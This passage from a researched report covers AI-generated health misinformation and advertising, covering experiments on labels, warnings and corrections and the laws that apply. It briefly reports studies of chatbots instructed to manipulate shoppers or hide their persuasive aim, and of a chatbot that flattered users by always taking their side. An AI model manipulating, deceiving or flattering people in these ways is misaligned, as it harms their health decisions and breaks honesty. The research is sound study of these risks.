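Participants read each story only once, so the study may underestimate the effect of seeing a story repeatedly. Van der Linden and colleagues explain that repetition makes a claim seem truer even when people know it is false, and that this perceived truth rises most over the first few exposures. AI can cheaply repeat one claim through fifty different presenters, though the researchers did not test that.

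The effect on intentions that van der Linden and colleagues report is small on average but varies between behaviours. In one experiment, a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 made people less willing to keep their distance from others. It had much less influence on their plans to socialise safely.

### From plans to observed actions

Greene, Brassil and colleagues (2025) later tested actual behaviour in *Evaluating real-world effects of one-off fake news exposure*. They ran a study of 2,397 people using an invented news story about food contamination, then invited 143 of them to a laboratory to taste the foods in question. The story did not significantly change people's attitudes to the food or how much of it they ate. A second study with 417 people indicated that this result was not specific to one story.

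This is some of the most direct evidence available on observed health-related behaviour, and it suggests that a single fake article does not control what people eat. But 143 people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and those who were badly frightened by the story may have turned down an invitation to eat the food. In a third study, with 413 people, misinformation about climate change reduced signatures on an online petition but did not affect two other behaviours.

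Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that false claims can have larger effects on behaviour. The study that linked Italian news coverage of the autism myth to lower childhood immunisation was a quasi-experiment, meaning that it compared groups whose exposure differed because of events rather than assignment by researchers. This design provides weaker evidence than random assignment but stronger evidence than a survey of people who believe the myth. News coverage can reach parents repeatedly and through outlets they trust, unlike a single unfamiliar article in an experiment.

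Studies that measure behaviour are rare. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a systematic review of health misinformation in which 49 per cent of the studies found damage to beliefs, attitudes or intentions, but few had measured behaviour directly.

### A small effect on a large audience

An effect too small to notice in one person can still matter across a country. Jennifer Allen and her colleagues used this reasoning to estimate that unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories on Facebook had 46 times the influence of flagged misinformation. They applied results from experiments with 18,725 participants to about 233 million US Facebook users, according to the Network Science Institute's *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2025).

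An example with invented figures shows how the arithmetic works and where it goes wrong. Suppose an AI-made video falsely claims that a vaccine causes infertility. In an experiment, it lowers the share of people who intend to get vaccinated by half a percentage point. The video then gets 10 million views online.

| Step | Assumption | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Simple multiplication | 10 million views × 0.5 percentage points | 50,000 |
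| Overlapping audiences | Each viewer saw the video four times, so there were 2.5 million viewers | 12,500 |
| People already convinced | 60% of viewers had already rejected the vaccine, compared with 20% in the experiment | 6,250 |
| Intentions not acted on | One in five of those who changed their plans skips the vaccine as a result | 1,250 |

The third row adjusts the experiment's result for the different audience online. In the experiment, only the 80 per cent of participants who had not already rejected the vaccine could lose their intention to get it, so an average fall of 0.5 points across all participants means an average fall of 0.625 points in that group. Online, people who have not already rejected the vaccine make up only 40 per cent of viewers, perhaps because the platform shows such videos mainly to people who like them. The average fall among all viewers is therefore 40 per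 cent of 0.625, or 0.25 points.

The final figure is a fortieth of the first, but 1,250 people going without a vaccine because of one video is still serious. A human-made video with the same claim might have had much the same effect, so AI is not necessarily responsible for all of them.

These corrections could also understate the effect. Watching a video four times may be more persuasive than watching it once, even if it is not four times as persuasive. The petition experiments also suggest that people who already reject the vaccine in principle may still be influenced in what they do. Excluding them from the calculation would miss effects such as a parent cancelling a vaccination appointment.

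Small effects are also difficult to measure accurately, and multiplying them by the number of views multiplies the error too. Suppose 5,000 people in the experiment watched the video, 5,000 watched an unrelated clip, and about half of each group intended to get vaccinated. The margin of error would be about plus or minus two percentage points. Across 10 million views, the estimate would range from 250,000 people abandoning their plans to 150,000 people deciding in favour of the vaccine, so the experiment could not establish whether the video had any effect.

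The comparison by Allen and her colleagues is more robust than a head count of this kind. If only one in five people acts on a changed intention, for flagged and unflagged stories alike, both totals shrink by the same proportion and the ratio stays at 46.

### Vaccination, smoking, treatment and injury

None of the experiments above shows that false AI-made content changed whether people got vaccinated, started smoking or gave up a medical treatment. The closest evidence on vaccination comes from a helpful chatbot for parents, which increased the number of children who received or booked the HPV vaccine. This makes it plausible that a harmful chatbot could reduce that number, but does not show that one has. There is good evidence that marketing leads people to start smoking, but it comes from advertising made without AI.

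A 2026 literature review by Baydili and colleagues found a lack of direct evidence that incorrect AI advice leads to delayed treatment, misuse of medicines, complications, hospital admissions or deaths. Most studies had checked whether chatbots' answers were accurate, complete and safe. The reviewers searched two academic databases and did not attempt a complete systematic review. They warn that relevant studies may exist outside the literature they covered.

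In 2025 *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published a report on a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and used for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not tell what he had asked or exactly what ChatGPT had advised. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, it mentioned bromide as a substitute without a specific health warning.

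This case connects a chatbot's answer with a physical injury more closely than any of the experiments do. But one case cannot show how common such injuries are, and it probably involved a careless answer rather than a deliberate attempt to mislead. The *Salmonella* infections from moringa capsules differ because contamination caused them.

Delayed treatment is harder to trace to a chatbot than poisoning is. Baydili and colleagues describe a test in which researchers gave 20 invented cases of suspected mouth cancer to Gemini and Grok, repeated over seven days. Both models recommended the right kind of referral at least 90 per cent of the time, but Gemini failed to recommend a professional examination in two high-risk cases. A real patient who received that answer might wait months before seeing a doctor, and the case would then look like any other late diagnosis unless the patient mentioned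 the chatbot.

In a survey of 400 cancer patients and relatives, 24 per cent had used generative AI for information about cancer, and 69 per cent of those users had not told their doctors. Medical records could therefore omit most of the cases in which AI influenced a decision, whether the advice was good or bad.

There is even less evidence on whether deepfakes change what people do. In an experiment on cancer prevention, people who watched a deepfake believed more misinformation than people who read false text, but only after the researchers adjusted for participants' prior beliefs. The two groups did not differ overall in whether they intended to check the information. The findings Baydili and colleagues report from this experiment cover beliefs and intentions, not whether viewers later skipped a screening appointment or stopped a treatment.

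## Do labels, warnings and corrections weaken the effect?

Some of these measures weaken the effect. An "AI-generated" label barely changes how persuasive a text is, though it makes people slightly less likely to believe a misleading picture. A dishonest seller can also leave the label off. Warning people that an AI system may try to persuade them has cut its influence by about half in experiments on politics, and correcting a false claim also helps. Few of these experiments concerned health, and none tracked what people later bought or which treatments they took.

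Labels and warnings can carry four quite different messages:

- AI made this.
- This AI is trying to persuade you.
- AI content can mislead.
- This claim is false.

Only the fourth concerns the truth of a particular claim, and Baydili and colleagues accordingly distinguish labels about origin from warnings about accuracy.

### "AI made this"

In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, Lim and Schmälzle (2023) tested labels on messages that discourage vaping. They showed 142 people aged 18 to 24 30 messages, half written by an LLM called Bloom and half taken from Twitter. About half the participants saw a truthful label on each message. Everyone rated the messages on a five-point scale for how well they discouraged vaping.

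The AI-written messages scored 4.31 and the tweets 4.18 without labels, compared with 4.23 and 4.21 with labels. Labels narrowed the gap between the two kinds of message by a statistically significant amount, though neither change was significant on its own. In a second experiment, 183 adults each picked the five best messages. Among people with average misgivings about AI, those who saw labels picked about 0.5 fewer AI-written messages than those who didn't.

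A bias this small would do a seller little harm. But people were rating helpful messages, and they might react differently to a label on a vape advertisement.

The penalty may be larger when the alternative is a trusted institution. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people disliked GPT-3's vaccine messages when the label named an AI instead of an authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Baydili and colleagues report that an "AI-written" label made texts debunking misinformation seem less persuasive, even if a person had written them. Labels can therefore make honest communicators somewhat less credible.

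A labelled message may still change people's minds, even if they think less of it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured the opinions of 1,601 Americans before and after they read a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes or importing medicines. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

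On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about two points. The label also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result.

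### Pictures and deepfakes

Labels have more effect on pictures. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans, who each saw a social media post with a misleading AI-made image. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for a "false" label and 0.27 for a "manipulated" one. The "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post, while the other two labels made them less willing to share it.

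A picture can serve as evidence that something happened, but not once viewers learn that AI made it. An argument about college athletes may be just as good whether a person or AI wrote it. If this explains the difference, a label could help against Medvi's before-and-after photographs of invented customers. It would probably do less against a picture of a young woman vaping on a rooftop, because viewers don't treat that picture as evidence.

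People find video harder to discount. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) describe three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the second, participants watched a fictional local official apparently admit to taking a bribe. Some saw a real actor and others saw a deepfake. The table shows how many judged the official guilty based on the video.

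| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 90% |
| Deepfakes exist | 63% | 82% |
| This video is a deepfake | 47% | 66% |

When noise drowned out the confession, only 10 per cent judged the official guilty because of the video. Each group in the table had about 40 people or fewer, so the percentages are rough. Even so, the specific warning clearly reduced the deepfake's influence but did not remove it. Across the three experiments, about half of those who saw a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the official guilty. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story, since the official was fictional.

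A viewer might know that a surgeon on TikTok is a deepfake and still think the advertised probiotic works. Discrediting the person on screen may not help either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) tested this with a fake witness who accuses someone else of a crime, and found that attacking the witness's credibility did not make the warnings more effective. Falsely warning that the real video was a deepfake made people less likely to believe it, so a mistaken warning could also lead people to doubt a genuine doctor.

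### "This AI is trying to persuade you"

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a statement of purpose. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot used the same model and instructions for everyone, and only the information on the screen around it varied.

| What participants saw | Average rise in support (100-point scale) |
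|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label was prominent, and 97.8 per cent of those who saw only the label remembered it. It failed, probably because it told them nothing new. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. Someone who takes Melanskia, the invented Amish woman, for a real person would learn more from a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore apply their conclusion only to chatbots, not to posts in a feed.

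The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue, its method and an order to hide its aim. Participants who read this mentally argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered most. The order to hide the chatbot's aim would make many people suspicious, and an ordinary sales chatbot might have no such instruction to reveal. The effect could also fade once people had seen the same notice many times.

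### "AI content can mislead"

A general warning can work nearly as well if it mentions persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to an LLM about housing or another political subject, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that LLMs make unintentional mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that LLMs may present only one side.

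Warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). The reduction averaged about two points on a 100-point scale, because the LLMs had not moved some opinions far. The warnings did not significantly lower trust in generative AI overall. In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the LLM would argue, and this gave no clear extra protection.

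Vaguer or differently aimed warnings have been less effective. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) placed ChatGPT's own disclaimer, that it "can make mistakes", after a misleading article. The disclaimer had no detectable effect on how much readers relied on the article.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong" slightly reduced their trust in it, but did not reliably change how right they felt or whether they wanted to make amends.

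This may be because flattery works by making people feel understood, and the banner left that feeling intact. A chatbot that reassures someone who wants to stop taking blood-pressure tablets may be more like the flattering AI than like an LLM arguing about housing. If so, a warning could lower the patient's opinion of the chatbot without changing their decision.

### "This claim is false"

Spearing and colleagues also compared discrediting AI in advance with correcting the claims afterward. In their second experiment, 620 Americans read either a neutral text or an article supporting trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT had supplied the article's arguments, along with invented experts and statistics. Some readers first saw a 301-word passage on how AI reproduces bias and fabricates evidence. Others read a 77-word correction after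 the article, and another group read both.

| Intervention | Effect on reliance on the article |
|---|---|
| Discrediting AI in advance | 0.25 standard deviations lower, which could be due to chance |
| Correction afterward | 0.36 standard deviations lower |
| Both | No longer distinguishable from people who had read only the neutral text |

The passage made people trust AI-generated information less in general, but many still accepted the article's arguments, perhaps because they didn't know enough economics to spot the errors. Similarly, a shopper could distrust AI and still not know whether a tired person's liver is full of toxins. A correction, however, can explain why that claim is wrong.

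The experiment does not prove that correction works better than advance warning, because the difference could be due to chance. The correction was also brief and did not answer every false argument. Spearing and colleagues note that earlier research found a larger average effect of 0.82 standard deviations for corrections. They avoided health as a subject because false health claims could harm participants.

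Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,393 people in which a prompt to think about accuracy encouraged them to check health misinformation and made them less willing to share it. Such a prompt can be shown before anyone has fact-checked the claim, which matters when sellers can produce new claims faster than fact-checkers can answer them.

### Letting an AI do the correcting

AI can also correct misinformation in conversation. One well-known experiment with such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22 per cent, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026).

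Rani and colleagues tested whether people also learn to spot falsehoods on their own. In three sessions over a month, 67 participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged them again, then judged new items alone.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers had already removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong. On the new items, people's unaided accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and the whole decline came from failing to recognise fakes.

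The study had no group that practised without AI, so the decline could be due to fatigue or boredom rather than the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by a smaller amount that could be due to chance. But there was no sign that people had learned anything lasting, so someone who asks a chatbot about one dubious health product may have to ask again about the next.

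In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, 99 Polish students each read one of the AI-written dialogues about exercise. Students who more readily admitted the limits of their health knowledge found the pseudoscientific versions less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but they were no more sceptical of the accurate one and no better at recognising that AI was involved. The study is small and doesn't show that teaching humility would help, but it suggests that people can resist a bad health claim without knowing that AI wrote it.

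### From politics to health

Both results in which a warning halved an AI's influence come from politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which earlier research had found AI persuasive. Orchinik and Rand note that their topics have reasonable arguments on both sides, and that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. Whether turmeric destroys tumours is a factual question, and a warning might prompt a patient to look up the answer or might do little for someone who badly wants the cure to be real.

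Advertising also differs from these conversations because most shoppers already know that an advertisement is trying to sell them something. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research showing that disclosure adds little when the purpose is obvious, which may be one reason why "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce an LLM's influence on people choosing e-books. An invented doctor who seems to be giving free advice hides the intent to sell, so the notice "This doctor does not exist, and the account earns a commission" could have a larger effect, though none of these experiments tested a notice like that.

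Warnings could also weaken useful persuasion. If a health agency had to disclose that its chatbot aims to persuade parents to accept the HPV vaccine, fewer parents might agree to it. The political experiments do not show how large that drop would be.

### Who attaches the label

In all these experiments, the researchers ensured that the label appeared. Online, whether one appears often depends on the seller, who may lose clicks by disclosing that AI made the ad. Melanskia's account, for example, carries no label.

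Even an effective label has a small overall effect if few advertisements carry it. Suppose 1,000 supplement advertisements each bring in ten sales, and a label halves the sales of any advertisement that carries it. If sellers label 200 of them, total sales fall by 10 per cent, from 10,000 to 9,000. The most deceptive advertisements are probably among the 800 without a label. The law can require labels, but sellers who already advertise with fake doctors may ignore that requirement.

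Platforms could add some labels without the seller's help, for example by checking for hidden watermarks like the one in the fake "Dr Alejandro Gómez" video. But a watermark shows only that AI made the video, and "AI-generated" is the message with the weakest record. A statement of purpose depends on what the seller reports. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that this may be misleading, so they argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A correction requires someone to check the claim, but they can do so without the seller's cooperation. When fifty accounts post the same script about turmeric, one check could cover them all.

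## Which laws and company rules apply, and are they enforced?

Rules against false health claims already cover AI-made advertisements, and regulators in the US, the UK and South Korea enforce them against companies they can identify. They work poorly against anonymous affiliates and foreign sellers, and seldom apply to an attractive picture of a lawful but unhealthy product. Makers of AI tools have fewer duties. The US government brought one case against a company whose tool wrote fake reviews, then reversed it. Nobody has reported a fine for health advertising under the European Union's new AI rules.

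### False claims by advertisers

To prove an advertisement deceptive in the US, the FTC must show that it included or omitted something that was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and was material to the consumer's choice. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) sets out this test, which does not depend on how the advertiser made the advertisement. A video of an AI-made doctor praising a useless capsule is deceptive for the same reasons as a video of a hired actor doing so, so the FTC does not need a new AI law to act against it.

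The Nevada company TruHeight has sold supplements that are supposed to make children taller since at least 2020. In April 2026 the FTC alleged that the company had no reliable scientific evidence for its claims and that its employees had written several thousand five-star customer reviews. The FTC also alleged that bots ran fake profiles that posted software-generated comments on TruHeight's Facebook and Instagram pages. The charges did not depend on whether that software was generative AI. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but the FTC required TruHeight and its two owners to pay only $750,000 because they could not afford the rest.

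In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies its existing advertising code to AI. The ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* mentions a ruling against an advertisement for an AI product that made medical claims without authorisation and discouraged essential treatment. The code also restricts endorsements of supplements by health professionals, real or not, so the ASA does not have to prove that a doctor in an advertisement is an AI-generated fake. When it investigated Nutrisslim's advertisements for a prostate supplement, it challenged the professional endorsements separately from the medical claims.

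The ASA also uses AI to search for advertisements that may break the code. This search found a Facebook advertisement for a "doctor-formulated" prostate supplement from Impact Supps, and the ASA upheld both of its objections in December 2025, five months after the advertisement appeared. A ruling on Facebook advertisements for testosterone treatment took seven months, from January to August 2026, according to the ASA. A seller with an AI video tool can replace an advertisement in an afternoon. Because the ASA cannot fine anyone, a ruling has little effect on a seller who has already replaced the advertisement.

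### Medicines

The FDA regulates medicines in the US, and a supplement advertised as a treatment for kidney disease can count as an unapproved drug. By March 2026 the FDA had sent thousands of letters about misleading drug advertisements in six months, more than in the previous decade. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports another 25 letters in June to companies selling compounded weight-loss drugs. Some of the companies had claimed that their drugs came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy".

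These letters are warnings with no penalty attached. Companies that received one in March had 15 days to respond, after which the FDA could ask a court to stop their sales or seize their products. The FDA's powers here are also limited because compounded drugs are exempt from most of its consumer advertising rules, according to Mondaq's *FDA takes aim at drug ads*. This helps explain why the March letters focused on who made the drugs and whether they were the same as approved ones.

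### Affiliates and sellers abroad

A brand remains responsible for its advertising when outsiders do it. The FTC holds that a company can be liable for fake reviews by third parties acting on its behalf, regardless of its contracts, according to the lawyer Claudia Lewis. In June 2026 the FTC sued Amare, which sells a children's supplement called Kids Happy Juice through a network of "brand partners". Frankfurt Kurnit's *Happy Juice, Unhappy FTC* describes allegations that Amare made false claims and let these partners do as they liked on social media. The FTC then asked a court to hold Amare in contempt of an earlier order against its former chief science officer, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Announces Contempt Motion Against Dietary Supplement Provider* (2026). Neither action had produced a reported judgment by then.

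Amare's partners belonged to a sales network with records, which anonymous accounts may not. When a TikTok account uses an invented grandmother to recommend a capsule, the regulator has to find out who runs the account and then show that this person was acting for the brand. Rosabella's parent company disputes this connection to the brand in its lawsuit with a competitor.

Enforcing the rules against foreign sellers is even harder. When the FDA sends a letter to a company outside the US, it may alert the authorities in that company's country, Fierce Pharma reports. Any action then depends on that country's regulator, and the company may not have customers there.

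### Tobacco

Tobacco rules can cover an advertisement that contains nothing false. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty in force since 2005, requires its parties to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship as far as their constitutions allow. Such a ban covers an AI-made picture of a glamorous smoker as well as a painted billboard.

The treaty has gaps, however. The US signed it but never ratified it. It defines tobacco products as those made at least partly from tobacco leaf, so whether it covers vapes and nicotine pouches depends largely on national law. The treaty's secretariat can't fine companies, so enforcement is left to each country. In France, the media regulator Arcom has made the National Committee Against Smoking a trusted flagger, which means platforms must give priority to its reports of illegal content. The committee's *STOP warns of the tobacco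 industry's use of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that stronger advertising bans are pushing the industry towards digital channels that are harder to control. No authority appears to have announced a penalty for an AI-made tobacco advertisement.

Many other unhealthy products have no equivalent treaty. The ASA says that legitimate businesses may advertise products that some people object to, as long as they do it responsibly. A brewery that uses AI to make fifty pleasant beer advertisements for adults may therefore break no rules, even if people drink more as a result.

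### Invented people in advertisements

South Korea has gone furthest in regulating AI-made endorsers. Since 1 June 2026, advertisers there have had to display the words "virtual figure" near an AI-made person for as long as that person is on screen. Blog posts must carry a similar notice in the title or at the beginning. *Don't Be Fooled by AI Doctors... Ads Must Now Label 'Virtual Figures'* (Kim, 2026) notes that an advertisement can still be misleading if a labelled character describes an experience that nobody had.

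For health products, the government then replaced disclosure with a ban. The Korea Times' *Korea to ban ads on food, drugs, cosmetics featuring AI-generated experts* (2026) reports that the new rules began to take effect on 27 November and violators must suspend their business or their advertising and sales. Under the food law, the ban covers realistic AI-made voices, pictures and videos that could make people think an expert recommends the product. Other AI-made food advertising remains legal. Several experiments suggest that labels do little to weaken a message, which would support a ban, but this one is too recent to have a track record.

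South Korea had already punished the use of AI-made doctors under an older ban on advertisements in which doctors or pharmacists recommend such products, according to Asia Business Daily. In June 2026 the food and drug ministry announced that it had caught a company using an AI-made doctor on YouTube to sell ordinary food as a way to reverse ageing. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun reports in *누구나 속을 수밖에…유튜브 ‘AI 가짜 의사’로 81억원 매출 올린 업체* (2026) that the company sold 650,000 units in nine months for 8.1 billion won (roughly $5 million to $6 million). These figures do not show how many customers the doctor persuaded. The ministry had the advertisements blocked and sent the case to prosecutors. This is the clearest enforcement result against an AI-made doctor, though it came after nine months of sales.

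Since June 2026, New York State law has required anyone who makes an advertisement to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know it contains. A synthetic performer is an AI-made person who does not resemble an identifiable real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Harry Chang claims to have earned many times these amounts from one supplement video, so a successful seller could treat such a fine as a business expense. No penalties under the law appear to have been made public.

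China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Its older advertising law is stricter on health products and forbids endorsers of any kind in advertisements for medicines and health foods. The sources on these laws contain no example of a penalty for a health advertisement under the labelling rules.

### The EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI system. It also requires businesses to disclose deepfakes. The duty extends to AI-made advertising and marketing, with fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, according to *EU, 챗봇·딥페이크에 ‘AI 생성’ 표시 의무…위반시 매출 3% 과징금* (류, 2026), ZDNet Korea's summary of a Financial Times report.

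The Act's definition of a deepfake covers content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. A fake video of a real cardiologist clearly qualifies. A video of a wholly invented doctor is more debatable, although a lawyer could argue that it qualifies if it shows a fake consulting room at a real hospital.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest stronger rules for chatbots that try to persuade people, modeled on the EU's separate regulation of political advertising. That regulation requires advertisers to name the sponsor and to explain how they use any personal data to choose the audience. A similar rule for supplements would require the seller to tell shoppers that it sponsors the chatbot giving them health advice.

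Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. For a case to fall under its main ban on manipulation, the following must be true:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
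4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A chatbot that frightens a diabetic patient into giving up insulin could meet all four conditions. The third can be hard to prove. In Google DeepMind's supplement experiment, a chatbot instructed to manipulate people did not clearly increase the number who paid for a trial. The picture of a young woman vaping on a rooftop would probably fail the first or second condition. According to the Act's introductory text, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. No fine under Article 5 or Article 50 for health or tobacco advertising appears to be public.

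### The Rytr case

US regulators tried to hold Rytr responsible for what customers might do with its AI writing assistant. The tool had 43 preset uses, including "Testimonial & Review", for which a customer chose a tone, typed a few words and received a finished review. Given only "this product" and "dog shampoo", it wrote a review in which a delighted owner said their dog now shed less and had a shinier coat.

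The FTC's *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, a complaint from September 2024, states that 24 subscribers to Rytr's AI writing tool had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. Unlimited use cost $29 a month. None of the complaint's examples concerned a medicine, but the tool could presumably have invented patient testimonials just as easily.

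The FTC charged that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. It also charged that the service was an unfair practice because it was likely to cause substantial harm and had little or no legitimate use. According to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*, Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to stop selling any service that generated reviews.

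Ferguson and another Republican commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, had voted against the case. Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the commission voted 2–0 to set the order aside. The FTC concluded that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. President Trump had told the agency in his AI Action Plan to look for such orders.

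Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* reports that about 30 minutes after announcing the reversal, the FTC announced warning letters to ten companies about possible fake reviews. The agency was therefore still pursuing businesses that used fake reviews. According to Reed Smith, the new order also accepts that a supplier can be liable if it gives sellers deceptive marketing material, supplies an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law.

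### Should toolmakers be liable?

Ferguson mainly argues that Rytr's tool had an obvious honest use. A satisfied customer who finds writing difficult could ask for a first draft and correct it. People can also deceive others with pencils, printers and word processors, and nobody holds the manufacturers responsible. Ferguson cites a 1984 case in which the US Supreme Court declined to hold the maker of Betamax video recorders liable for copyright infringement, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. He also points out that the FTC had not identified any published review written with Rytr.

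Consumer groups doubted that the honest use mattered much in practice. Truth in Advertising (2024) argued that consumers have no economic reason to pay for help with reviews and that Rytr seemed to market its service to companies and marketers. The order banned only one of Rytr's tools and did not restrict its advertisement generators. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that fake reviews persist because of a lack of consequences, including for platforms that tolerate or facilitate them.

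The two sides disagree partly about evidence. Ferguson is right that the complaint did not trace any review to a deceived shopper. But he accepts that a supplier can be liable if it has reason to know what a customer is doing. Rytr's own records showed 39,200 reviews of replica goods generated in a month, and it is hard to think of an honest purpose for that many. A narrower order could have let ordinary customers draft reviews while requiring Rytr to investigate anyone who generated thousands.

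The public-health case for making AI tool companies responsible is that regulators can find them. One company's safeguard can block requests from thousands of affiliate marketers who would be slow and expensive to trace individually. Some image generators already refuse almost every request for pictures of glamorous teenage smokers, so refusal is feasible. But a determined seller could switch to a more permissive tool.

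General-purpose systems have many more legitimate uses than a review generator. A film-maker or an anti-smoking campaign may need a picture of a teenager smoking. Researchers may need pro-tobacco tweets to train a system that detects them. If the law made developers liable for every misuse, they might refuse all these requests.

Free expression is another objection in the US. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the First Amendment protects, to varying degrees, both AI companies' editorial choices and their users' rights. It was responding to a different proposal, which Ferguson issued in July 2026, to treat certain AI outputs as potentially deceptive. Opponents call that proposal unconstitutional regulation of speech, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026).

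The strength of this objection depends on the content. US courts do not protect misleading commercial advertising, so the objection is of little help to someone selling a fake cancer cure. It is stronger for a false article about vaccines that promotes no product, or for truthful advertising of a lawful product. A law that made toolmakers liable only for false claims in product advertising would avoid much of the conflict, but it would not cover the example of the vape on the rooftop.

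### AI developers' own rules

Developers also set their own rules for customers. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid scams, impersonation and helping minors obtain age-restricted goods, but they contain no general ban on marketing tobacco to adults. NewsGuard's test of Google's image tool showed that a written policy is weak evidence of what a system will do. No major developer appears to publish how many customers it has banned for deceptive health advertising.

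Chatbots that carry advertising need another set of rules. In January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to test advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not show them near sensitive subjects such as health. No independent check of these promises appears to be public.

Advertising inside a chatbot's answer would be much harder to police than advertising kept separate from it. In *Advertising in AI systems*, Wu and Bao (2025) give the example of a patient who describes symptoms and receives a list of remedies, where a sponsored product might not stand out. A regulator can rewatch a television advertisement, but a chatbot may word its answer differently each time, so an unlawful recommendation may be hard to reproduce. Wu and Bao propose that AI companies record the source of each part of an answer so that auditors can identify sponsored material.

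The largest developers also have safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's original 2023 framework included persuasion. The April 2025 version removed it and left it to the company's usage rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, defining it as systematically making large changes to people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in severe harm.

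A chatbot that turned millions of people against vaccines might reach DeepMind's threshold, but one affiliate's liver video would not. Both frameworks are voluntary, and neither company appears to have reported withholding a model because it was too persuasive about health.

### Platforms

Meta, Google and TikTok ban paid advertisements for tobacco and vapes, but researchers who tested Facebook's advertisement approval and Instagram's age checks found that enforcement is uneven. The rules also apply less clearly to influencers who seem to be posting for fun.

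TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-made content, and Meta labels some of it. Both systems depend partly on creators' honesty. When people report fakes, the outcome varies. TikTok was slow to ban the account that imitated a Liverpool professor but removed other impersonators after fact-checkers sent it a list.

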